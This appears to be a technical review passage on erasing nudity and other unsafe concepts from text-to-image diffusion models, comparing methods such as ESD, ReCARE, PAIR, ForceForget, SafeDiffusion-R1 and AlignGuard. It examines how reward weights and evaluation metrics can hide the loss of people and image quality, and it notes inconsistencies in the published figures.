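Describing the concept more fully doesn't solve the problem either. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran ESD with longer and longer lists of words for nudity. Erasure soon stopped improving, while FID got worse. They then added example images to the training, but this raised the same problem because an unsafe image also contains a face. Their method therefore uses the word for the concept to pick out the relevant visual features and reduces the influence of the rest.

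Erasure can also damage every image, with or without people, because the guidance formula uses e(no prompt) at each step, whatever the user has typed, and fine-tuning can shift this prediction too. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) reported in *All but One* that ESD and a related method changed the layout of images, and could make objects fall apart, before erasing the concept well. They proposed a penalty that holds the no-prompt prediction at its original value.

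### The CARE score

Kim and colleagues use the name CARE (co-occurring associated retained concepts) for harmless things that tend to appear alongside the erased one. For nudity they chose "person". They had GPT-5 write test prompts on a fixed pattern, such as "a person depicted in austere lateral portrait", and generated images from these with each erased model. CLIP then compared every image with the word "person" and with 80 object labels from COCO. The score is

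CARE score = (images that match "person" better than all 80 labels) / (all images)

If CLIP picked a word at random, the score would be about 0.01. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after erasure. Three of the methods are new here. SPM adds a small adapter to the model, FMN suppresses attention from image locations to the concept, and AGE replaces the concept with a related one that it selects during training. The last column gives the share of images from 88 I2P prompts, with no attack, that NudeNet classified as nude.

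| Model | CARE score | FID | CLIPScore | Nude images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 14.12 | 0.3136 | 35.2% |
| SPM | 0.96 | 14.62 | 0.3125 | 14.1% |
| FMN | 0.95 | 13.95 | 0.3111 | 32.7% |
| MACE | 0.95 | 12.70 | 0.2931 | 0.0% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 13.75 | 0.3045 | 3.2% |
| UCE | 0.83 | 14.31 | 0.3117 | 2.3% |
| RECE | 0.83 | 14.62 | 0.3097 | 0.9% |
| AGE | 0.79 | 11.25 | 0.3006 | 0.2% |
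| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 15.53 | 0.2925 | 23.6% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 17.83 | 0.2907 | 0.0% |

The usual quality measures barely reflect the loss. AdvUnlearn fails on nearly two thirds of the portraits, yet its FID is only 1.4 points worse than the base model's. AGE fails on a fifth of the portraits but has the best FID in the table, better even than the base model's. AdvUnlearn mostly loses the people that MACE keeps, but the two have almost the same CLIPScore.

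A high CARE score means little if the method has erased almost nothing, as with FMN. MACE removed all detected nudity on these prompts and still generated people, so erasing nudity doesn't have to remove people too. However, the strongest attack in the study brought nudity back in 62% of MACE's images. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train against adversarial prompts, had the two lowest scores. A plausible reason is that a prompt that restores nudity also restores a person, so each extra round of erasure suppresses people further.

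The choice of word matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for ten words that tend to accompany nudity:

| Word in the prompt | AGE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| human | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| figure | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| model | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| mannequin | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| woman | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| lady | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
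| girl | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| mistress | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| venus | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

AdvUnlearn can still draw people, since it does so for most prompts with "woman" or "lady", but it seems to have lost much of the connection between the word "person" and pictures of people. That would make sense for a method that changes only the text encoder. It might also help explain the good FID, since everyday captions often mention a man or a woman instead of "a person". STEREO, which changes the denoising network, scores badly on all ten words, so its damage seems to extend beyond the connection between particular words and images. None of the ten words refers to men, so it is unclear how well the models would handle "man" or "boy".

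### How reliable the scores are

To check the CARE score, Kim and colleagues had people count the images that contained the protected concept. Across methods, the counts and the scores had a correlation of 0.905. This figure pools three erasure tasks (nudity, Van Gogh's style and tench, a fish), so it doesn't measure the score's accuracy on people alone.

The researchers note one exception, STEREO on "person", where the CARE score was lower than the human count. The images contained human figures, but these were so degraded that they were barely recognisable. The CARE score counts an absent person and an unrecognisable one as the same failure, so STEREO's 0.11 does not mean that 89% of its portraits were empty.

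The researchers also replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a different model for comparing images with text. Under SigLIP, AdvUnlearn has the highest score, 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the base model. AGE has the lowest, 0.12, and STEREO (0.28) scores higher than ESD (0.23). These results are inconsistent with the researchers' statement that the order of the methods stays consistent and AdvUnlearn remains the weakest. The rank correlation between the CLIP and SigLIP scores is only about 0.26, where 1 would mean an identical order.

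Perhaps 0.80 is a misprint for 0.08, which would fit the text. But even without AdvUnlearn, the rank correlation is only about 0.6. SigLIP also ranks "person" first for fewer than half of the base model's images, so it may be unreliable on these portraits.

The paper has other inconsistencies:

- The table with the SigLIP results also lists CLIP-based scores of 0.91 for UCE and 0.96 for RECE, where the main table has 0.83 for both. MACE and FMN differ slightly as well.
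- AGE has a CARE score of 0.79 in one table and 0.56 in another. Its overall rating is 0.56, so this is probably a copying error.
- The overall rating, which combines resistance to attack, CLIPScore and the CARE score, does not follow from the published formula for five of the methods. MACE should get about 0.39 instead of 0.10, and SPM about 0.67 instead of 0.30.
- AdvUnlearn produced nudity for 23.6% of ordinary I2P images but only 1.2% under an attack designed to bring nudity back.

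Discrepancies this large make the order of the methods scoring between 0.79 and 0.96 unreliable. The much lower scores of AdvUnlearn and STEREO are more credible because the researchers also show sample images in which both methods fail on "A person".

They also ran a small experiment without CLIP. They retrained STEREO with different lists of harmless words to keep stable, prompted it with "A person" and used YOLO, an object detector, to look for people. The detection rate was 44% with ImageNet class names, 71% with a dictionary of 3,000 common words, and 68% with a GPT-5 list of harmless things that often accompany nudity, including beaches, saunas and yoga.

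Protecting the single word "figure" produced a rate of 92%, but protecting "person" produced only 64%. The obvious remedy, adding "person" to the retain term, therefore works less well than adding a near-synonym, and a developer could not have predicted this from the words alone.

### ReCARE

Kim and colleagues' own method, ReCARE, chooses the words to protect automatically. It works in four steps.

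1. Stable Diffusion generates 500 images from "A photo of a nude person". For each image, CLIP picks the 50 best-matching words in its vocabulary, and the 100 words that recur most often become candidates.
2. The program measures how far each candidate lies from "nudity". For embeddings of length 1 the distance is √(1 − s²), where s is the cosine similarity between the two words. A word with s = 0.8 has a distance of 0.6, and one with s = 0.2 has a distance of 0.98.
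3. It sorts the candidates into six clusters and discards two of them. The cluster closest to "nudity" contains words such as "naked", and the one furthest away contains irrelevant words such as "scarlett".
4. It tests each remaining word by leaving it out of its cluster. If the average of the other words then lies clearly further from "nudity", the word was pulling the cluster towards nudity, and the program drops it. Examples are "stripped" and "body".

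Between 40 and 70 words usually survive. For nudity they include "person", "woman", "human", "figure" and "goddess".

Training then uses these words in the retain term, in prompts such as "A photo of a person", and in the erasure target. ESD sets its target by subtracting the concept from the prediction for an empty prompt, while ReCARE subtracts the prediction for nudity from the base model's prediction for the protected words. The model's output for the prompt "nudity" therefore shifts towards ordinary people rather than towards no particular subject. The whole process takes about 28 minutes on one H100 processor.

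On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReCARE has a CARE score of 0.94 and an FID of 13.85, with no detected nudity on the unattacked prompts. Its scores on the ten words range from 0.91 to 0.99. Most of its improvement over STEREO, whose search for adversarial embeddings it borrows, probably comes from building both the retain term and the target out of words that accompany nudity. The filtering can't account for most of it, because the CARE score was still 0.88 when the researchers skipped that step and used all 100 candidates.

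A gap of a few points in CARE score between two methods may be noise, because the score did not change steadily as the weight of the retain term rose from 0.5 to 1.5. It went from 0.88 to 0.85, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.82. CLIP both selected the protected words and scored the results, and all ten test words came from the protected list. A fairer test would use words for people that ReCARE had not trained on, such as "nurse" or "grandfather". Testing "body", which ReCARE deliberately leaves unprotected, would also be useful.

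### Using a clothed person as the target

Another way to separate nudity from the person is to compare two images that differ only in the clothes. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, call their version PAIR. They generate nude images with the base model, have an editing program dress the people without changing the pose or background, and throw out pairs whose layouts differ too much. The target for the nude image becomes

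e(clothed) − η[e(nude) − e(clothed)]

In the toy network with η = 1, this is 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, the target that removes nudity and keeps the person. The person's contribution appears in both bracketed terms, so it cancels out.

Lee and colleagues do the same with text, subtracting the embedding of a prompt like "woman in the apartment" from that of "naked woman in the apartment" to get a direction for nudity alone. AGE, described in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), searches for a nearby concept to use as the replacement, such as "Model", "Drawing" or "Toy".

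PAIR's measured benefit is smaller than one would expect from the argument for it. Kim, Cha and colleagues compared each erased model's images with the originals from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using SSIM, a measure of how closely the structure of two images agrees. On a scale up to 100, PAIR scored 75.1, ESD 74.6, RECE 72.0 and AGE 71.3. SPM scored higher than all four, at 80.7, but left nudity in 25% of the images. A method gets a higher SSIM score when it changes images less, even if it should have changed them more. When the researchers trained PAIR entirely on faulty pairs, SSIM rose to 78.1, but the share of images with nudity also rose, from 2.7% to 11.3%.

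In another test, people chose which of four methods best removed nudity while preserving the rest of the image. They chose PAIR 49.2% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Neither test used harmless prompts for images of people, so it is unclear whether PAIR would do well on the CARE score.

### When the person disappears

A model trained to suppress nudity can leave out the person, draw them so badly that they are hard to recognise, or draw an otherwise convincing person with a third arm. All three outcomes pass standard nudity tests because none shows nudity.

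*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) adds a category for collapsed images, such as those in which no recognisable person remains. The vision-language model that sorted the images agreed with human judgements on 93% of a sample of 43 sexual-content images. On one set of 79 unsafe prompts, RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced no fully nude images, but 45.6% of its images had collapsed, compared with 3.8% for the base model. On another set of 151 prompts, the figures were 28.5% and 0.7%. ESD's images collapsed much less often, at 7.6% and 4.0% on the two sets. UCE matched the base model's collapse rate on both sets but left far more nudity.

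These prompts were adversarial requests for nudity, so the results don't measure the same thing as the CARE score. Kim and colleagues report that RECE keeps people in 83% of harmless portraits, but it still loses them in up to half of its responses to unsafe prompts. A developer may not mind that loss, since a user who asks for nudity isn't entitled to a good picture. But it matters when a harmless prompt happens to resemble an unsafe one.

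A model can score better on nudity detectors by drawing fewer people, because the detectors also flag images that aren't explicit. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 test images, although a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. Covered people, male torsos and even suits of armour can trigger the detector, and a model that stops drawing people avoids many of these false alarms.

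The problem also occurs in video. In *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, Chen and Feng (2026) checked how many of the frames that showed a person in the original model's output (CogVideoX) still showed one after suppression. T2VUnlearning removed nudity from 88% of the videos, more than any other method they tested, but often did so by removing the person. Their own method, SIRUS, removed nudity from 80% of the videos and kept a person in 78.5% of the frames that originally showed one. Without one of its components, SIRUS kept a person in 87.9% of these frames but removed nudity from only 42% of the videos.

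### Wrong limbs and hands

The CARE score would probably miss most anatomical errors, since CLIP can still match a portrait of someone with six fingers to "person". YOLO and the person count for video have the same limitation. Measuring anatomical errors requires human raters who look for them or a detector trained to find them.

Researchers have built such detectors for ordinary generators. Annotators for *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) marked badly drawn faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet, and extra and missing parts, in images from SDXL, DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) distinguishes extra, missing, deformed and fused parts, and reports how often popular models produce them. *ArtifactLens* (2026) uses vision-language models to find such errors, and notes that some earlier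 benchmarks cover extra or missing parts but not deformed ones.

No known study has compared the anatomy in a model's images before and after nudity erasure, either with one of these detectors or with human raters. Existing human evaluations measured other things. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five annotators judged 20,000 images from ten erasure methods, but only marked each as nude or not nude. The raters for PAIR gave an overall preference. The anatomy check in *VisualErase* tests whether explicit body parts are recognisable, not whether a body is well formed.

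The closest evidence concerns feet, a harmless body part that NudeNet can detect. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that "nudity" is most strongly associated with female breasts, while "person" and "body" are more strongly associated with feet. Protecting "person" should therefore do more to preserve feet than protecting something as generic as "a photo". The AGE paper reports that its method retains feet while removing the sensitive parts. But these results only measure whether feet appear in the image, so a malformed foot would still count as a success.

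The claim that erasing nudity gives people extra fingers or twisted limbs is plausible but untested. Ordinary generators make these mistakes too, so a test would have to give the base model and the model trained to avoid nudity the same harmless prompts and the same starting noise. It would also have to count errors per person drawn. Otherwise, a model like STEREO could appear to have better anatomy than the base model because it draws fewer recognisable bodies.

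## Safety rewards and preference training

Reward and preference training use judgements of finished images instead of a word such as "nudity". A developer can therefore favour images that show the same person with clothes on, which erasure has trouble producing. But a model can also learn to avoid nudity by leaving people out of its images, depending on how the developer scores them.

### Quality minus a penalty for harm

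The simplest objective uses two scores for each generated image x. The quality score q(x) measures how good the image is, and the cost c(x) measures how strongly a detector suspects the harm category. Training changes the model's weights to make the average value of

q(x) − λ c(x)

as high as possible. The number λ sets the weight of safety relative to quality.

Suppose the model can answer a prompt with one of three images. The table gives invented scores and the resulting totals.

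| Image | Quality | Cost | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 6 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Clothed person | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Empty landscape | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At λ = 2, the clothed person scores highest, as the developer intended. At λ = 6 it ties with the landscape, and at λ = 10 the landscape scores highest. The nude image already scores below the clothed one at λ = 0.12, so raising λ from 2 to 10 has no benefit here and only teaches the model to leave people out.

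The clothed person has a small cost because detectors make mistakes, and NudeNet flags some covered bodies. The clothed person and the landscape earn the same reward when λ, the weight on the cost, equals the difference in quality divided by the difference in cost, or 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. Above that threshold, the landscape earns more. A better detector that gave the clothed person a cost of 0.01 would raise the threshold to 30. A quality score that took account of the prompt would also raise it. If the user had asked for a person and the landscape's quality fell to 0.1, the threshold would be 14. A developer who watches only the nudity rate won't notice when λ passes the threshold, because the rate stays low or keeps falling.

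In the extreme case, the reward includes no quality score. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward that fell as an image came closer to a prompt for nudity. The average unsafe score dropped from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5. The model had collapsed towards structureless images that resembled no prompt, safe or unsafe, because the reward penalised only similarity to the nudity prompt.

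### ForceForget and the alignment reward

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) describes a milder form of the same problem. The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images from the prompts "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". A classifier gives each image a "neutral" score and a "porn" score, and the safety reward is the neutral score minus twice the porn score.

According to the paper, a model trained with this reward alone can drift towards arbitrary content, because the classifier recognises only a limited range of things. The CLIPScore on ordinary captions fell modestly, from 31.05 after 10 rounds of training to 29.84 after 50. The paper also lists a score of 21.16 after 40 rounds, which is either a misprint or a brief collapse.

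They therefore add an alignment reward with two parts. For the first, a captioning program describes the generated image, a filter deletes sexual words from the description, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the remaining text. "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", so the model is rewarded for keeping the woman and her hair. For the second, CLIP compares the image with a fixed phrase, "a photo of person wearing cloth".

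The fixed phrase probably does more than the caption to prevent drift. The caption comes from the generated image, so a landscape would match its own caption about as well as a portrait would. Only the fixed phrase favours a person over a landscape. In the invented example, it would raise the clothed person's quality score and leave the landscape's low.

Training on the alignment reward alone kept the CLIPScore almost steady, at 31.15 after 10 rounds and 31.01 after 50. On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, 93.9% of this model's images had no detected nudity, compared with 96.1% for the model trained on the safety reward alone. The alignment reward also suppresses some nudity because it rewards clothing.

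The full method adds the two rewards with equal weight. Doubling the weight of the safety reward removed less nudity, contrary to what one would expect. After 60 rounds, 98.0% of images contained no nudity with equal weights, compared with 82.0% when the safety reward counted double and 91.4% when the alignment reward did. These may be single runs, so chance could explain part of the difference. Even so, changing the reward weighting λ did not trade quality for safety in a predictable way here.

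Han and Li counted 38 exposed body parts in the finished model's output on the full I2P set, compared with 810 for the base model. FID rose from 19.6 to 26.7, and CLIPScore fell from 31.3 to 30.5. RECE left 92 exposed body parts in the same comparison but had a better FID of 22.1.

Han and Li also tested whether the model could still draw particular people, which few papers on rewards do. They generated 2,750 images of 110 celebrities and ran a face recogniser on them. It identified the right person in 90.7% of ForceForget's images, the second-best result among the methods compared, while MACE and Co-Erasing (the text-and-image method of Li and colleagues) often failed to produce the celebrity's likeness. ForceForget's score shows that the model had not learned to avoid people. But the test measures only whether faces are recognisable, so it doesn't show whether bodies and hands were preserved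 equally well. Some harmless images were degraded, and Han and Li note that reinforcement learning can push a model towards a cartoon-like style.

### SafeDiffusion-R1 and the choice of safe phrases

SafeDiffusion-R1 avoids a separate penalty by changing what counts as a good match. It uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, to embed a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction v. If a prompt's embedding t points away from v, the program replaces it with

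t + 0.5 v

and rescales the result to length 1. The reward is the similarity between the generated image and this shifted embedding. The model itself still receives the original prompt. For "a naked woman on a beach", the shifted embedding should still contain the woman and the beach, so a picture of a clothed woman there should score better than an empty landscape.

For each prompt, the model generates 16 images, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. For example, in a smaller group of four images scoring 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, the average is 0.25, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. Training uses only the differences within each group, so prompts with unusually large rewards don't dominate it.

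Kumar, Deria and colleagues tested a default setting and a stricter one that penalises unsafe images without using safe phrases. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images from I2P prompts, and the share of images that Q16, a classifier for many kinds of offensive content, classified as inappropriate.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed parts | Inappropriate, all categories | Sexual | Harassment | Illegal activity |
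|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 646 | 48.9% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Default setting | 31 | 18.1% | 11.6% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Strictest setting | 15 | 33.4% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 40.4% |

The strictest setting removed 16 more exposed body parts than the default, but left nearly twice as many inappropriate images overall. It did slightly worse than the base model on harassment and illegal activity. Even among sexual prompts, Q16 flagged more than twice as many images as under the default setting. The paper concludes that an overly restrictive reward makes the safety training generalise less well to related harms. The figures in the table show a loss of safety beyond nudity, but do not cover harmless content.

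The evidence on harmless prompts is mixed. In the default setting, CLIPScore barely moved, from 0.313 to 0.311, but FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. ESD scored 40.7 and UCE 37.4 on the same test. Kumar, Deria and colleagues attribute the higher FID to training on synthetic images, which differ from the photographs used as the reference. A reward based on human preferences, or the drift towards illustration that Han and Li mention, could also move the model's outputs away from ordinary photographs. Under any of these explanations, someone who wants an ordinary photograph would still be worse off.

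A poor choice of phrases can make the model much worse. A longer list of safe phrases in the paper's appendix includes "a peaceful outdoor landscape", "a cute animal photo" and a food photograph, while the unsafe phrases describe naked people and sexual acts. The direction from the unsafe phrases to the safe ones points away from people as well as from nudity, so it could recreate the landscape problem inside the reward. One version trained with many varied safe phrases scored only 10.8 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects in the right colours, numbers and positions, compared with 42.1 for the base model. The paper is unclear about which run used which list, so the landscapes and animals may not have caused the low score.

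### Limiting the change to part of the image

A more direct way to stop a model from replacing a person with a landscape is to penalise changes to everything except the offending region. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, do this during training. From the same prompt and the same starting noise, they generate one image I₀ with the base model and one image I with the model in training. A mask M marks the problem region of I₀ with ones and the rest with zeros. Training maximises

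r(I) − β ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

where r is the safety reward, ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, and β sets the strength of the restriction. Inside the mask, 1 − M is zero, so changes there are free. Outside it, every change costs something.

In the invented example at λ = 10, the clothed person scored 0.3 and the landscape 0.5. Suppose that adding clothes changes the pixels outside the mask by 0.05, while replacing the whole scene changes them by 0.6. With β = 1, the clothed person's total becomes 0.25 and the landscape's −0.1, so the clothed person now scores higher even though λ is too high.

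The program creates the mask without human labelling. It calculates which pixels most affected a sexual-content classifier's score, smooths the result, keeps the areas above a threshold and enlarges them slightly. It does this only during training, so the finished model generates images without any extra computation.

Xing and colleagues tested Focus-N-Fix on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 prompts that were not sexual but produced overly sexual images, such as one for a statue of a mermaid. Eleven people compared each new image with the base model's. The most useful comparison is with DRaFT, the reward training method that Focus-N-Fix builds on, because the two differ mainly in that Focus-N-Fix restricts the region it changes.

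| Method | Safety improved | Safety got worse | Prompt match or visual flaws got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| SLD | 63% | 8% | 41% |

The restriction halved the collateral loss and also improved safety. Adding a mask to another method, which applies the reward during sampling instead of training, cut that method's losses from 42% to 27%. This makes it more likely that the mask itself reduces the loss.

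Focus-N-Fix also reduced performance on ordinary prompts less than DRaFT did. The researchers generated four images for each of 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts, a varied test set, and automatically scored how well the images matched the prompts. Scores fell significantly less with Focus-N-Fix than with DRaFT on basic prompts and on those involving perspective, properties and positions.

A quarter of the images in the human test still got worse in some respect, and the base model had failed on all 100 prompts. The method also requires the harm to be in a specific part of the image, as exposed skin and blood are. In a scene of harassment, each person may look harmless, and the problem may be how they are arranged. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a mask cannot help with qualities of the whole image, such as style.

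### The preference loss

Preference training replaces the numerical reward with pairs of images for the same prompt, one preferred (x⁺) and one rejected (x⁻). The loss for language models compares the probabilities of two answers, but a diffusion model has no convenient way to calculate the probability of an image. The diffusion version of the loss therefore uses the denoising error E, which is the model's error in predicting the noise added to an image. Roughly, a model with a low error on an image is likely to produce images like it.

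For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(−β{[E_new(x⁺) − E_base(x⁺)] − [E_new(x⁻) − E_base(x⁻)]})

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first square bracket is the change in error on the preferred image since training began, and the second is the change on the rejected one. The loss falls when the first is lower than the second.

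Suppose both errors start at 0.20. Both brackets are then zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training lowers the error on the safe image to 0.18 and raises the error on the unsafe one to 0.23, the expression in braces is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. With β = 20, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If the error on the safe image rose to 0.22 and the error on the unsafe one to 0.27, the braces would contain 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05, and the loss would again be 0.31, even though the model had become worse at drawing both images. Preference training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will remain as good at drawing the safe images, although comparing it with its base version discourages large changes.

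### AlignGuard

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, apply this loss to seven harm categories at once. An earlier version of their method had the name SafetyDPO. They build the pairs automatically:

1. They start from 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories that I2P covers.
2. A language model writes short unsafe captions for each concept, then rewrites each caption without the harmful content.
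3. The image generator that they intend to train draws both captions. This gives 23,690 pairs, of which they use 15,690 for training.

The loss uses each pair twice, once with the unsafe caption as the prompt and once with the safe caption. The safe image is preferred both times. The first term teaches the model to ignore the harmful part of a request. The second resembles a retain term, but its prompts are similar to the harmful ones instead of coming from a generic list.

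Liu and colleagues found that performance fell as they added concepts to a single training run, so they train a separate small add-on to the weights, called an expert, for each category. To combine the experts, they run 100 unsafe prompts through each one and record how strongly every unit responds. For each position in the network, the merged add-on copies the unit from the expert that responded most strongly on the most prompts. For example, if the violence expert's unit responds most strongly on 55 prompts, the sexual expert's on 30 and the hate expert's on 15, the merged add-on uses the violence expert's unit.

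The table shows the share of unsafe images on the 8,000 held-out caption pairs and on I2P, along with quality on 3,000 COCO captions.

| Model | Unsafe, held-out captions | Unsafe, I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| with ESD | 22% | 25% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

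On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loss of quality is small for such a large reduction in unsafe images. On SDXL the loss is larger, with FID up by 6.3 points. ESD was given only the seven category names to erase in this comparison. When Liu and colleagues gave UCE all 723 concepts, only 2% of its images for the held-out captions were unsafe, the lowest share of any method, but it no longer produced recognisable images of anything (FID 245, CLIPScore 3).

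The choice of preferred image affects both quality and safety. When the researchers used a black image as the preferred answer to unsafe prompts, FID rose to 85.4 and 21% of the images were still unsafe. A matching safe image gives the model something useful to draw. Dropping the second loss term also worsened quality and safety, raising FID to 74.8, lowering CLIPScore to 30.8 and leaving 16% of the images unsafe.

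Giving the add-on more capacity made the model safer up to a point. Beyond that, more capacity damaged the model without making it safer. The rank in this table sets how many independent changes the add-on can make to each weight matrix of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Rank | Unsafe images | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 68.7 | 32.9 |
| 4 (the published setting) | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| 8 | 3% | 73.4 | 31.9 |
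| 16 | 3% | 77.7 | 31.0 |

Raising the rank from 8 to 16 worsened FID by 4 points with no gain in safety. A developer who checked only the share of unsafe images would see no reason to prefer the smaller, rank-8 add-on.

The model may also learn more than safety from the pairs. Liu and colleagues describe the two captions as differing as little as possible, but they ask the language model for a very positive statement and even allow it to contradict the original. A street fight might therefore become a celebration, which differs in mood as well as violence. If the experts learned a general preference for pleasant scenes, that would help explain why each one reduced unsafe images in every category. The hate expert cut unsafe images in the sexual category from 54% to 11%, further than the sexual expert did (16%). The researchers suggest that the categories share visual features, such as the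 blood in both violence and self-harm. Harmless but sombre prompts, such as a funeral or a war memorial, would help distinguish the two explanations, but COCO's everyday captions contain few of those.

AlignGuard's good FID and CLIPScore results don't establish that it still generates people, because the same measures failed to reveal that people were missing from images after nudity erasure.

AlignGuard's safety results look much weaker in a later comparison. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the method under its old name on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. On captions from the same dataset, it reduced unsafe images only from 43% to 36%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 51% to 7%. On SDXL, it reduced them from 48% to 45%. Differences in the trained weights or settings could be responsible,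 and ESD and UCE also did poorly in this comparison. Until someone explains the gap, AlignGuard's small loss of quality is hard to interpret, because a version that barely reduces unsafe content would also do little damage to image quality.

### Different limits for different users

A single safety limit for all users, from parents to medical illustrators, removes content that some users have good reason to want. Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA), a method by Lei and colleagues, gives the model a description of the user along with the prompt. A second set of cross-attention layers processes the description and adds its output to that of the original layers. The base model's weights don't change.

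The training uses the preference loss with the user as an extra input, so which image in a pair is preferred depends on that user. For a violent prompt, the safe image is preferred if the user bans violence, and the violent image is preferred if the user allows it. For a safe prompt, the safe image is always preferred. The researchers left illegal content, intellectual-property infringement and political content out of the personal settings because they think the limits on these should be the same for everyone.

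The 1,000 users are simulated. A program assigned each one attributes such as age, gender, religion and health, and a language model predicted what that person would want to avoid. The table gives results on SDXL for three of five test profiles, from the most permissive (L1) to the strictest (L5). The unsafe share comes from the researchers' own test prompts. HPS predicts human preference, and the aesthetic score predicts attractiveness. Both scores are for images generated from COCO captions, and higher is better.

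| SDXL | Unsafe images | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.0% | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| AlignGuard | 46.5% | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| PSA, L1 | 39.0% | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| PSA, L3 | 29.1% | 0.301 | 5.81 | 35.9 |
| PSA, L5 | 9.6% | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.3 |

Moving from L1 to L5 removes three quarters of the remaining unsafe images but lowers all three quality scores. A permissive user therefore avoids most of the quality loss that a strict user accepts. Lei and colleagues attribute L1's high scores to relaxing over-cautious restrictions. That can't explain why L1 outscores the base model, which had no such restrictions. The extra quality more likely comes from the training images or the preference training itself.

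On Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the drop in CLIPScore appeared even under the permissive profile, L1. The score fell from 33.4 to 32.0 at L1 and to 31.5 at L5. L1 also cut the share of unsafe images from 50.5% to 25.6%, so permissive users probably lost some content that they would have allowed.

A simpler version might avoid part of this. When the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model only a list of banned and allowed categories, without the user's personal attributes, CLIPScore stayed at 33.6, about the same as the base model's. With the attributes included, it fell to 32.2. The full version followed users' limits more often, in 64% of cases against 51%, as scored by a language model. But the users were invented, and guessing someone's tolerance from age or religion risks stereotyping. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let users set their limits directly.

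### Plain fine-tuning on safe images

A developer who has pairs of safe and unsafe images can train the model without a preference loss, by teaching it to produce the safe image when it receives the unsafe prompt. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) reports such an experiment on a model that draws an image as a sequence of tokens. Each token refers to an entry in a codebook, a table of vectors that stand for small patches of an image. The researchers fine-tuned only the codebook, using harmful prompts matched with images made from safe versions of those prompts.

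On I2P's sexual prompts, the share of unsafe images fell only from 0.128 to 0.106, while FID rose from 68.8 to 79.0. Every image draws on the same codebook, so changing an entry for bare skin could also alter faces and hands. AlignGuard reports a far larger reduction in unsafe images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an FID rise of 1.2 points. This is weak evidence in favour of preference training, because the two experiments used different kinds of model, different prompts and different weights. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same set of pairs with each loss separately.

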